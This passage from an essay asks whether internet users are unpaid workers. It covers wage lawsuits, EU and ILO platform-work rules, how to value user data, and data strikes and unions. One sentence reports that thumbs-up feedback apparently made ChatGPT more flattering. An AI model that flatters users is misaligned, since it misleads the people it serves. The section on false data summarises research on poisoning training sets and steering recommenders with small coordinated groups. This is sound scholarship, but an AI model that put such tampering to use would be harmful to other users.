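### AOL's volunteers

The AOL volunteers whom Terranova wrote about came closest to winning recognition as employees. In 1999 two of them, Kelly Hallissey and Brian Williams, sued AOL in Manhattan for back wages on behalf of an estimated 10,000 others. Their lawyer argued that people can't legally donate their labour to a for-profit business. He thought AOL might owe as much as $20 million, according to InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*.

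AOL's volunteers had a good deal of evidence that the company directed them. *Aol Case*, a page by Technologies of Politics and Control on a Harvard website, lists the requirements they cited: completing three months of training, filing timecards for their shifts and putting in at least four hours a week.

AOL also gave the volunteers free access to its service. This seemed a fair reward while other subscribers had limited access, but as AOL's charges fell, some volunteers complained that the company was taking advantage of them, as PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* reports. The Department of Labor stayed out of the dispute. AOL eventually settled for $15 million, according to a later lawsuit by one of the volunteers, which Courthouse News quotes. That is about $1,500 for each of the 10,000 volunteers, before legal fees.

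A settlement doesn't establish that the volunteers were employees, since companies settle for many reasons. Still, their free access looked more like a wage than free use of a search engine does. AOL gave them access because they moderated, and other people had to pay for it, whereas anyone can use a search engine for free.

### Bloggers and reviewers

In the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Tasini v. AOL, Inc* (2012), writers who had blogged unpaid for The Huffington Post sought a share of the news site's sale price rather than wages. AOL had bought the site for $315 million in 2011, and the writers wanted a third of that for the bloggers, as Mass Law Blog's *You Want to Blog for Huffpost?* (2012) explains. Their two claims were unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to pay for, and deceptive business practices.

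Both claims failed. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Tasini v. AOL, Inc*, people who volunteer their services without expecting money can't claim unjust enrichment afterwards. The deception claim failed partly because the law protected consumers, and the bloggers complained of harm to themselves as suppliers, so the court did not treat them as consumers. The bloggers had never asked the court to treat them as employees.

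On appeal, the bloggers said they had been duped into thinking they were writing for a public service, and would not have contributed if they had known the site would use their work to attract a corporate buyer. The appeals court replied that their formal complaint contained no basis for this claim (the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces the passage). Someone whose posts end up in a chatbot's training data has a similar grievance, because a company profited from her writing in a way she did not intend. To do better than the bloggers, she would probably have to show that someone had promised her that her posts would not be used this way.

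People who reviewed restaurants and shops on Yelp have sued for wages. *Yelp Customer Reviewers Sue to be Paid like Regular Employees* (Niland, 2013) describes a 2013 lawsuit in which reviewers said that the company paid some writers while others worked for "liquor, food, badges, trinkets, and titles". In *Lily Jeung et al v. Yelp Inc* (2015), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, three reviewers said that Yelp had "hired" them, told them how to write, and "fired" two of them without warning.

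Judge Richard Seeborg thought the Yelp reviewers were using employment terms to describe ordinary use of a website. He inferred that "hired" meant opening an account, which any member of the public could do, and that "fired" meant Yelp had closed the account, presumably for breaking its terms. In his view, the reviewers were at most volunteers, if they were performing a service for Yelp at all. He added that Yelp might profit from advertisements beside the reviews even if the writers weren't performing a service for it. His point directly answers the argument that users must be working because a company makes money from what they do.

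Seeborg also thought the reviewers had focused too much on the difference between employees and independent contractors. In his view, the court first had to ask whether they worked for Yelp at all, and then whether they were employees or volunteers.

The second half of Seeborg's reasoning is weaker than the first. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Court Says Yelp Reviewers Aren't Employees*, calls the result sensible but notes that American employment law has no real exemption for people who volunteer at profit-making companies, since anyone who provides services to such a company is normally either an employee or a contractor. A safer argument would be that reviewers provide no service to Yelp, though this is harder to believe of its most active reviewers. Yelp ran promotional programmes that encouraged members to write a lot and meet certain standards. Seeborg dismissed the case on the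 complaint alone, so nobody examined how those programmes worked. He gave the reviewers 20 days to file a better complaint but doubted that they could.

Paid online workers got further with the same wage law. In *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015), people who did small tasks through CrowdFlower sued over their pay, and the court had notices emailed to others who might join. The case reached the settlement stage, but the court refused to approve the deal the workers submitted in January 2014.

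### The reCAPTCHA lawsuit

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano came across a two-word reCAPTCHA while opening a Gmail account. She sued Google in January 2015, saying the company hadn't told users that one of the words helped it digitise text for its own projects. According to Courthouse News, she argued that Google was getting free labour.

But her legal claims had little to do with labour. Midpage's *Rojas-Lozano v. Google Inc* lists claims for unjust enrichment and for violations of consumer protection law in Massachusetts and California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Gabriela Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016) dismissed them all. Judge Jacqueline Corley said that Rojas-Lozano's lawyer should have asked her whether she would have solved the puzzle if she had known what it was for. She probably would have, since she wanted the account and the puzzle took seconds.

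The court also held that solving a CAPTCHA is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the relevant statute. Goldman (2016), in *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, found this puzzling, because goods and services normally cover everything people trade in a market. He expected other companies to rely on the ruling. The ruling doesn't settle whether CAPTCHA solvers are workers, because Rojas-Lozano never made a wage claim. She might well have lost one, since she expected no pay and didn't depend on Google for a living.

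Only the AOL and Yelp volunteers, then, asked courts to treat them as workers. The AOL group got money and the Yelp group got nothing. That fits the difference in how closely the two companies managed them, but two cases are weak evidence. No court appears to have ruled on a wage claim by chatbot users over training data. The lawsuits by authors and the New York Times don't depend on the plaintiffs having worked for an AI company.

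### The new rules on platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for people who work through apps to prove that they are employees. It requires courts to presume employment when the facts point to "direction and control", whatever the contract calls the relationship. The company then has to prove that the person isn't an employee.

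The directive covers small online tasks such as tagging, so it should help image labellers who get their work through a platform and do it in the EU, but not labellers in Kenya. It also restricts what platforms may record about the people who work through them, including the self-employed. For example, a platform may not process data about their private conversations or collect personal data while they aren't working or offering to work.

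Users mostly fall outside the directive because it applies only to platforms that organise work "in return for payment". That work must also be an essential part of the service, as driving is for a ride-hailing app. The preamble separately excludes those who organise volunteers. A volunteer moderator with timecards and a weekly minimum might therefore have a reasonable claim under American wage law and none under the directive. (The directive doesn't define payment, so a volunteer who received something valuable in return could perhaps argue the point.)

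EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. By 3 December, four countries had met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. In the other countries, workers will generally have to wait for national legislation before they can use the presumption against a private company.

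The ILO's treaty of June 2026, Convention No. 193, covers more people but draws a similar line. It gives platform workers, online or in person, the right to remove themselves from serious danger. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, says this right should let an online worker stop looking at harmful content. Like other ILO conventions, No. 193 binds only the countries that ratify it.

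The treaty includes the self-employed, so users aren't excluded merely for having no employer, but the payment requirement still excludes them. The searcher also fails the condition that somebody has requested the service, since she is the one making the request. A chatbot user who picks the better of two answers does something the company asked for, but the company owes her no payment for it.

Neither text is much evidence about what users are doing, because its drafters were thinking of couriers and cleaners. A payment requirement is also circular when someone's complaint is that she should have been paid. The treaty partly avoids this circularity by defining payment as the amount due under national law, agreements or contracts, including money that a company wrongly withholds. But whether a user is due anything then depends on national law, and therefore on tests like the one in the Alamo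 ruling.

### Management by software

Those who think companies direct users can point out that a boss needn't be a person. According to the directive's preamble, software increasingly does what managers used to do, such as assigning tasks, giving instructions, evaluating results and offering incentives. De Stefano suggests that ratings, monitoring and the power to close accounts can all be evidence of control. Social networks have most of these. The feed controls what people see, notifications prompt them to return, and badges reward those who contribute a lot. It isn't obvious why software that ranks posts couldn't count as a manager if software that ranks couriers can.

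The usual reply is that users don't have to do any task and aren't penalized if they don't. This is true of most users, who can ignore a social network's notifications without penalty. Platform workers, by contrast, can be penalized for not working. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo over a system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. Simet and Bacciarelli describe research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

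| | Rideshare driver | CAPTCHA solver | Yelp reviewer | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | The app offers trips | The website | The reviewer | The searcher |
| Does anyone check how well they do it? | Yes, through ratings | Yes, before letting them in | Loosely; Yelp encourages certain standards | No |
| What happens if they refuse? | Lower ratings, and perhaps no more trips | They can't enter the website | Nothing | Nothing |

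Steering people is also different from directing their work. A supermarket puts the milk at the back so that customers walk past the biscuits. It may control their route more closely than many managers control their staff, but they are still customers because nobody judges how well they shop.

Default settings are even less like management. GitHub's default lets it train on Copilot users' code if they do nothing, whereas a manager usually wants people to do something. So defaults are better evidence that companies take users' data than that users work for them.

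The argument that users lose something by leaving is stronger, but it mostly concerns a different kind of dependence. The Alamo associates depended on what they received for working. A woman who stays on a social network for her cousin's news would lose that news by leaving, but not by refusing to post. In its 2015 terms, Facebook required people to allow commercial use of their data before they could have an account. This put real pressure on them to give permission, but it didn't require them to post anything.

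The Yelp reviewers had some reason to compare losing an account with dismissal, since closing an account is the nearest thing most websites have to a sanction. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Those workers lost income when their accounts were closed, whereas a reviewer loses an audience. Businesses also ban customers, as when a pub bars someone for being rowdy. Closing people's accounts for contributing too little would be a stronger sign that a company was treating them as staff.

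### Where control is strongest

By that standard, CAPTCHAs involve more control than almost anything else a user does. The website sets an exact task, checks the answer and turns away anyone who gets it wrong, which is closer supervision than most managers provide. But the control lasts only seconds and creates no obligation to come back, so solving a CAPTCHA looks more like meeting a condition of using the site than doing a job.

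In the early word puzzles, only the control word could keep a visitor out, so a wrong answer to the other word, the one the company wanted transcribed, carried no penalty. The website that turned people away also often belonged to a different organisation from the one collecting the transcriptions. In Rojas-Lozano's case, Google both controlled access to the account she wanted and collected her answer.

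Volunteer moderators can be under looser control at any given moment, but for much longer. AOL's volunteers had training, shifts and a minimum number of weekly hours, so they resembled staff in nearly everything except pay. A volunteer who runs a support group on Facebook may put in more hours than they did, but she decides when to log on and can hand the group to somebody else. If Facebook set her shifts, her case would be much more like theirs.

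This gives companies a reason to manage their volunteers less closely. A site that drops the timecards reduces its legal risk and may still get most of the work, because people who care about a community will often look after it without instructions. Anyone who thinks these volunteers deserve pay has reason to see this as a serious weakness in using direction as the test.

A company that wants training data has a better reason not to tell searchers what to do. Their clicks are useful because they show what people choose when they are looking for something themselves. If the company told someone to click on the third result, the click would show only that the person could follow instructions.

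## How much users' data is worth

A search company values its users' clicks highly, but it is much harder to say what any one user's clicks are worth. Google's results would stay as good for everyone else if one person stopped searching, but if all its users stopped, Google would lose one of the main things that make its results good. People who want companies to pay users tend to quote what everyone's data is worth, while people who find the idea silly tend to quote what one person's data is worth, so both can have their figures right.

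### One user and a billion users

Software that learns from examples usually makes fewer mistakes as it gets more of them, but each new example helps less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

$$E(n) = n^{-0.1}$$

where *n* is the number of users whose data the company has, and *E* is the error rate compared with what it would be if the company had only one user's data. The formula is purely illustrative, and the 0.1 doesn't come from any real product.

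With a billion users, *E* is about 0.126, so the data has removed about 87% of the error. If one user leaves, the error rises by about one part in ten billion, which nobody could detect. If half of them leave, it rises by about 7% (2 to the power of 0.1 is 1.07). If all but one leave, it becomes about eight times as high.

Multiplying the loss from one user leaving by a billion doesn't give the loss from a billion users leaving together. If each loss is one part in ten billion, the total is only 10%, because we calculate each loss as if everybody else stays.

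### Dividing up the total

Suppose this company's data is worth $10 billion to it, and that the value is proportional to the error the data removes. If the company split that value equally, each user would get $10. If it instead paid each user the marginal value of their data, which is what it would lose if only that person left, each would get about 14 cents. The company would then pay out $144 million in total and keep the rest.

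A third method uses the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It treats contributors as arriving one at a time. A person's Shapley value is how much the total rises when they arrive, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Everyone's values add up to the total.

In the example above, the users are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are also $10 each. Shapley values differ from equal shares when some people's data duplicates other people's. Suppose Ann and Ben ride the same bus, Cara rides another, and their phones report delays to a travel app company. The record of each bus is worth $6 to the company, and one passenger's phone is enough to provide it.

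| Method | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | $0 | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| Equal shares | $4 | $4 | $4 | $12 |
| Shapley value | $3 | $3 | $6 | $12 |

Payment by marginal value gives Ann and Ben nothing, because the company would lose nothing if only one of them left, although it would lose $6 if both did. The Shapley value seems the fairest of the three here, but it depends on who counts as a contributor. The passengers' records are useless without the company's software, and if the company counts too, its Shapley value is $7, Cara's falls to $3, and Ann and Ben get $1 each.

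### What more data does for a search engine

The best real-world figures on what users' data is worth come from the antitrust dispute over Google, which handles roughly 90% of web searches. Regulators want Google to share data with rivals, so economists and judges have had to work out what difference the data makes.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They measured how often people clicked on the results of queries that were new to Bing as more people made the same search. Clicking also changes for reasons unrelated to Bing's data, so they counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

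Each doubling of the number of searches for something raised Bing's click-through rate by roughly the same amount. The estimates imply that going from one search to 5,000 raises the rate by about 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. The second search therefore raises it about as much as the 5,000 searches that follow the first 5,000. Someone who asks a question that hardly anyone has asked before contributes far more than someone who types "Facebook", though few other people will ever benefit from that contribution.

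Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's overall click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, partly because they had to extrapolate from new queries to popular ones. The gain is small for so much data, but Bing already has a lot of its own, so the estimate doesn't show how much Google would lose if it had none.

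They also ran an experiment with 2,354 people in the United States who search on desktop computers. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks and secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of them. People noticed the results were worse, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance, though the data is also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. In a simulation based on these results, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's share at 88.9% and made the average user better off by one cent a year.

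The judge who ordered Google to share data in September 2025 had read an earlier version of the study by Allcott and colleagues and wasn't convinced that it settled the matter. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) points out that the study covers only desktop search, where Bing's quality is already close to Google's. Bing is far worse on phones, where it gets 1.3% of searches, so it might gain more from shared data there, and smaller search engines might gain more still.

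The opinion relies heavily on the court's 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. People enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking systems uses 13 months of clicks and queries, an amount that would take Bing more than 17 years to collect. An expert compared 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into the two search engines over a week and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

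These figures show how much more data Google has, but not how much the extra data improves its results. To judge the improvement, the court relied more on witnesses and Google's own documents. In one document, Google wrote of users, "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back." The founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo said that access to Google's data would probably speed up his company's work by years. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Google's willingness to pay to store all this data is stronger evidence that the data is valuable.

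The court accepted that data has diminishing returns, but thought it far from clear where they begin. It also heard that better software can make up for less data. RankEmbed, an AI model that helps Google rank pages, trains on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and gives better results, especially for unusual queries.

*How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2025) describes an experiment on Cliqz, a smaller, privacy-oriented search engine, that supports the judge's point about rivals. The researchers kept the search engine's algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data it could use. For some types of query, a small search engine could match Google's quality without personalising its results. The overall gap in quality came from rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the study, and more data on those queries improved the results.

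This is consistent with Allcott and colleagues' finding, even though the two studies seem to disagree about whether data matters. If each doubling of data adds about the same benefit, a search engine that starts with little data can double it many more times than Bing can.

### A dataset that almost nobody bought

Google has offered rivals a dataset of European searches since March 2024, as EU law requires. It left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed word for word in the previous 13 months, and the data was on average about four and a half months old when a buyer got it. Almost nobody bought it, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Without rare or recent searches, the dataset lacked most of what a rival would want, though the price may also have put some buyers off.

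On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google how it must share the data. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that the beneficiaries include AI chatbots that offer search. Rivals will get daily records that are much more detailed, at a price based on what the sharing costs Google. Google had wanted a price based on what the data is worth, but the Commission refused, Rijo reports.

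Sharing is due to start in January 2027, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA*. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google asked a court in late September to suspend the order. The American case is also on appeal, and both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

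Even a legal duty to sell the data won't produce a market price for it, because rivals will pay Google only for handling the data. They won't pay the people who searched.

### What users add to chatbots

There is less evidence about chatbots. Google doesn't use clicks and queries in the first stage of training its Gemini models, when they learn from huge amounts of text. It considered doing so but decided the benefits weren't worth the cost, according to testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't either. Google does use some "Search data" later, to train the model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, but nobody showed the court how much it uses or what difference that made. The judge found no sign that Google's search data had given Gemini an advantage over other chatbots. As of 2025, then,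 people who searched were mainly helping to train AI that ranks web pages.

Feedback from people who use an AI product directly can be worth more. Cursor's code suggestions improved after it trained its model on programmers' choices, although there were so many choices that no single one can have mattered much.

Data from chatbot conversations is less consistently useful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi studied the complaints and corrections people type when a chatbot gets something wrong. Training on what people said improved answers to short test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. Feedback can even have negative value. Users' thumbs-up clicks seem to have helped make OpenAI's ChatGPT more flattering.

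### When other people give your data away

One person's data can also be cheap because other people have already revealed most of the information in it. In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues call this a data externality, meaning that one person's decision to share affects people who had no part in it.

Suppose the correlation between Dana's habits and Eve's is 0.9, and each would want $10 to let a company know everything about her. If Dana sells her data, the company can use it to predict 81% of the variation in Eve's habits (0.9 squared). Eve has only 19% left to protect, so she will sell for $1.90. Dana can work out that Eve will sell, which puts Dana in the same position, so she accepts $1.90 too. Together they give up $20 worth of privacy for $3.80. With a correlation close to 1, they would get almost nothing.

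These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is the paper's. Dana and Eve would both have done better if they had both refused, but neither gains much by refusing alone. A low price for data therefore isn't good evidence that people don't care about their privacy.

The argument works best for a company that wants to know about Eve in particular, perhaps to sell her something. The price of her data also falls for a company that is training a traffic model and has no interest in Eve herself, because it can learn little from her data if it already has Dana's journeys.

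People can also share too much data because no individual has a reason to consider how sharing it affects others. In *Data Sharing and Market Power with Two-Sided Platforms*, Kirpalani and Philippon consider shoppers who tell an online marketplace about their tastes. The marketplace sells this information to merchants, who can then offer shoppers things they like. But the data also gives the marketplace more power over the merchants, so fewer of them may join, leaving shoppers with less choice.

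Someone who writes an unusual and excellent essay may also get nothing for it, but for a different reason. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that this is because information costs almost nothing to copy. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which is close to zero for a text that anyone can copy. Writers can charge for their work only if something limits copying, such as copyright or secrecy.

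This helps explain why the searcher's clicks are valuable to Google even though they took no thought. Google keeps them to itself, which makes them valuable to the company but doesn't benefit the searcher. Courts on two continents are now considering who else may have them. The poster may have put far more thought into her contribution, but other companies can copy it from the open web.

### Putting a sum on it

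Revenue and profit per user measure the success of an advertising business, to which users contribute their attention as well as their data. People estimating what users are owed often start with revenue. In the last three months of 2023, Facebook took in $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada, and $13.12 per user worldwide. The gap exists because advertisers pay more to reach Americans, who have more money to spend, not because Americans supply five times as much data as the average user. Arvidsson and Colleoni's figure for 2010, 70 cents of profit per user, is much lower than these revenue figures, partly because profit is what remains after a company pays for staff and computers.

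Another approach is to ask how much people would need to be paid to give up a service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) did this in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*. The median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. That choice was hypothetical, but the researchers paid some people to stay off Facebook for a month. The median person wanted about $48 for this in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

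More recently, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would want only $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 a year. People would hate to lose search altogether, but many don't much mind which company provides it. Offering Google users $1 raised Bing's share among them to 31%.

Both studies measure the benefit users get from a service rather than the value of what they contribute to it. That benefit is not evidence of a wage, because people usually get more from a product than they pay for it. Someone who would pay $500 for antibiotics and gets them for $10 is $490 better off, but hasn't earned that money by working. Counting access to search as a wage would imply, on the higher figure, that searchers are among the best-paid part-time workers in the world.

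The price of Meta's ad-free subscription is an unreliable measure of what users' data is worth, even though it is a real price for keeping one's data out of advertising. Meta introduced the subscription in Europe in November 2023 at €9.99 a month on the web. A year later, it cut the monthly price to €5.99. Users' data is unlikely to have lost 40% of its value in that year. Regulators were pressing Meta to offer a cheaper choice, and a company can set a price high to discourage people from taking the offer. The price also doesn't measure what posts are worth for training AI, since subscribers may go on posting as before.

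For CAPTCHAs, we can count time instead. To measure the puzzles' cost to society, Andrew Searles and colleagues estimated in *Dazed & Confused* that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. At $7.25 an hour, the American federal minimum wage at the time, those hours are worth about $5.9 billion. If three billion people had shared them equally, each would have spent about 16 minutes and earned about $2.

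Of these figures, this is the closest to a wage because it multiplies hours by an hourly rate. But it measures the value of the time people spent solving the puzzles, not what Google gained. Many of the puzzles served only to keep bots out, and Google disputes that it used the picture answers as labels at all. Even if it did, it would never have hired people to label traffic lights for 819 million hours, because it would have had enough labels long before then.

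These sums range from cents to thousands of dollars a year, which isn't surprising because none of them comes from an agreement to pay for a particular piece of work, as a wage does. Revenue and profit still give a rough limit on how much money there would be to share out, and the search studies suggest which users would hurt a company if they left together.

### Whether valuable data makes someone a worker

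People can create value for a business without working for it, as passers-by do for the landlord of a shopping street. This is a problem for the many arguments for calling users workers that start from the value they create. The value of data also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with users. When Google found that a new model could learn more from a hundredth of the data, the average click presumably became less important. If creating value made users workers, this change would have made them less like workers, even though they were using the search engine exactly as before.

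The opposite argument, that one user's data is worth too little for supplying it to count as work, is no better. Diminishing returns apply to paid data workers too. Once a company has ten million labelled pictures of cars, the next box an image labeller draws will barely change how its software drives. Drawing the box is still work, and it takes the same effort even if the company throws the box away.

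The company probably wouldn't pay her unless it expected the box to be worth at least what it pays, which explains why no company would hire someone to look up one more bus timetable. But plenty of work isn't worth what someone would be paid to do it. A volunteer who spends an evening knocking on doors for a candidate who wins by a landslide has still done an evening's work, even though it made no difference to the result.

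## What would change if users counted as workers

Users have little power over a company unless many of them leave at once. Workers have long dealt with the same problem by organising, and people who call users workers often hope that users will too. They have proposed strikes and unions for users, and some companies have started paying people for data. People have tried most of these ideas, at least on a small scale, usually without settling whether users are workers.

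### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to make a company's product worse. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this for a system that recommends films. They used a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens, and trained the system repeatedly, each time leaving out the ratings of a random 0.01% to 99% of users.

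The simulated strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the site, which could then offer them only the films with the highest average ratings. To score the system, the researchers held back some of each user's ratings. If someone had liked ten of the held-back films, they checked how many of those ten were among the ten that the system ranked highest for that person. The system found 77.4% of the films people liked when it had everyone's data, and 76.7% when 30% of users went on strike.

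These figures understate the strike's damage. MovieLens users like most of the films they rate, so this is an easy test, and a system that ignored personal tastes would still have found about 76%. Personalisation added only 1.4 percentage points, and the strike removed half of that. A strike by 37.5% of users would have made the system no better than an algorithm from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that such small differences can be worth a lot, because Netflix has valued its personalised recommendations at $1 billion.

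Strikes were weaker on a second dataset with 20 times as many ratings. A strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation, but roughly 30 of those 37 points came from the strikers losing their own personal recommendations. Factory workers on strike also lose their wages, but they stop production. Here, users who didn't join the strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% on the smaller dataset.

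The simulation also included boycotts, in which users deleted their data and left the site. A 30% boycott cut the share of liked films that the system found from 77.4% to 53.9%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the lost customers, since losing 30% of them would cut the share to about 54.2% even if everyone else's recommendations stayed just as good. In this test, users had far more power as customers who could leave than as suppliers of data. However, users who boycott a service have to give it up, whereas they can sometimes strike and lose very little, as when Copilot users opt out of training and keep all their features.

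Strikes by people with unusual tastes had more concentrated effects. When half the horror fans withheld their ratings, the system's score fell by 0.24% for the other horror fans and by 0.03% for everyone else. Such a strike would mainly hurt other horror fans, though a rival site might win some of them over.

The harder problem is getting people to join. A 30% strike against Netflix would have needed about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Vincent and colleagues thought 30% was realistic because about that share of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted or favoured a company for political reasons. But those people had not all joined the same campaign at the same time.

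### False data and help for a rival

Users can also put pressure on a company by giving it false data or giving their data to a competitor. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares these methods with strikes. Someone who hates pop music could leave a pop playlist running in an empty room, so that the streaming service recommends pop to other people who hate it. In some experiments, false data making up less than 1% of a training set noticeably changed a model's performance. But companies try hard to detect false data, and if they delete it, the campaign achieves no more than a strike would. Giving false data may also be illegal, and it makes the service worse for people who never agreed to take part.

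Small groups of users can have more effect by giving their data to a rival, which has less data and so gains more from each addition. Vincent, Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 20% of a company's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of its best possible performance. The competitor might still lack the money to challenge a big company. Helping a competitor this way is much closer to a customer switching companies than to a worker going on strike.

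Later research found that very small groups can steer a system if they choose their data carefully. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studied fans who try to get a music service to recommend a little-known artist by adding one song at well-chosen places in their own playlists. With as few as 60 playlists, they could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training data, while recommendations of other songs hardly changed. Another version of the study, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reports that the song was recommended up to 40 times as often as songs about equally common in the training data.

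This is an impressive result for 60 playlists, but what the fans want costs the company almost nothing, so it isn't evidence that users could make a company pay them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that such research assumes the company will train on the altered data, and users may not control whether it does. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) mentions free-riding among the obstacles. If a campaign wins better terms for all users, people who did nothing get them too.

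Chatbots have made it easier for companies to ignore most users. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, written for the AI products of 2026, accepts that larger training sets have weakened small strikes, but it is more hopeful about experts. As companies sell AI to more specialised professions, they need data and test questions from people who know the field, and there may be only ten of them. Those ten could bargain in a way that someone looking up a bus timetable can't, though companies already pay some experts very well.

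The guide also describes QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI that claimed 1.5 million participants. Use of Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot, seemed to be surging at the time. If that participation figure is right, the boycott was far larger than any known data strike. The participants acted as customers, so they didn't need to be classified as workers to take part.

### The Dutch data union

Activists in Amsterdam launched the Datavakbond, or "data labour union", on 23 May 2018. They hoped to elect leaders who would negotiate with Facebook and Google, according to The Star's *Facebook users unite! 'Data Labour Union' launches in Netherlands* (2018). Its possible demands included payment for data, more information about how the data was used, and a direct way to raise complaints.

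Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union* reports that the union had 1,300 members by its first meeting that June, and that 50 of them came. One of its champions was Paul Tang, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had taken the idea from Posner and Weyl's *Radical Markets*. He hoped for millions of members but thought the union could get a meeting with the companies before then.

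Five years later, the data union still hadn't begun bargaining. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, found it lobbying for policy changes and offering its members a privacy toolkit. It still aimed to negotiate with Facebook and Google in the long term. Duncan calls the data union model "largely unrealised" because nobody yet recognises these groups as the legitimate representatives of the people whose data they want to bargain over.

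Many more Dutch users joined a privacy claim against Facebook. About 190,000 of the country's roughly 10 million Facebook users had signed up with the Data Privacy Stichting, a foundation that brought the case with a consumer organisation, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The foundation won against Facebook's Irish company, but the court awarded no compensation at that stage. The foundation served a new summons on Meta on 1 March 2024, according to its *Uittreksel voor het centraal register voor collectieve acties* (2024), an extract for the Dutch register of collective actions.

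The comparison is a little unfair to the union, because joining a claim takes little effort and might bring in some money. Still, it suggests that Dutch users were more willing to complain as consumers than to organise as workers. Tang had criticised European privacy law for protecting people only as individuals, but the claim used that law on behalf of a large group.

European law now also allows a form of collective bargaining that doesn't require members to be workers. Under the EU's Data Governance Act, a data cooperative can negotiate the terms on which companies use its members' data, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains. The cooperative's powers are limited because, as Duncan notes, members can't transfer their data rights to it. It also has to cover its costs, and the Joint Research Centre says a non-commercial data union typically relies on volunteers for advocacy,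 negotiation and technical work.

### Bargaining and competition law

Writers and artists might have a better chance of bargaining collectively than ordinary users. In their 2025 proposal for collective bargaining over information, Vincent and colleagues suggest that journalists, researchers and artists appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies. Communities could do the same with records of their members' chatbot conversations. The representatives would negotiate the price, what companies may do with the material and what companies must report.

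Competition law is the main legal obstacle to users bargaining jointly over their data. Independent sellers who agree on a price risk being treated as a cartel, whereas employees can normally bargain through a union without that risk. Counting users as workers could therefore help them bargain together. But Vincent and colleagues propose a simpler solution, in which regulators state that joint bargaining over data is allowed, just as dairy farmers in many countries may bargain together.

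The representatives would also need something to withhold. An AI company has no reason to negotiate if it can copy the same articles from the open web, so under the proposal writers and publishers would block such copying as far as they can. Blocking comes too late for the poster's old posts if others have already copied them. Searchers have something to withhold, but there are far too many of them to organise.

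### Paying people for their data

In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed a "data dividend" that would give Californians a share of the wealth companies make from their data. He didn't say how much it would be or who would pay it, and the idea didn't become law. In 2020 the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang started the Data Dividend Project to try to win payments through the state's privacy law. Northwestern University's *What if we could check big tech* (2021) lists the project among the organisations trying to make it easier for users to act together.

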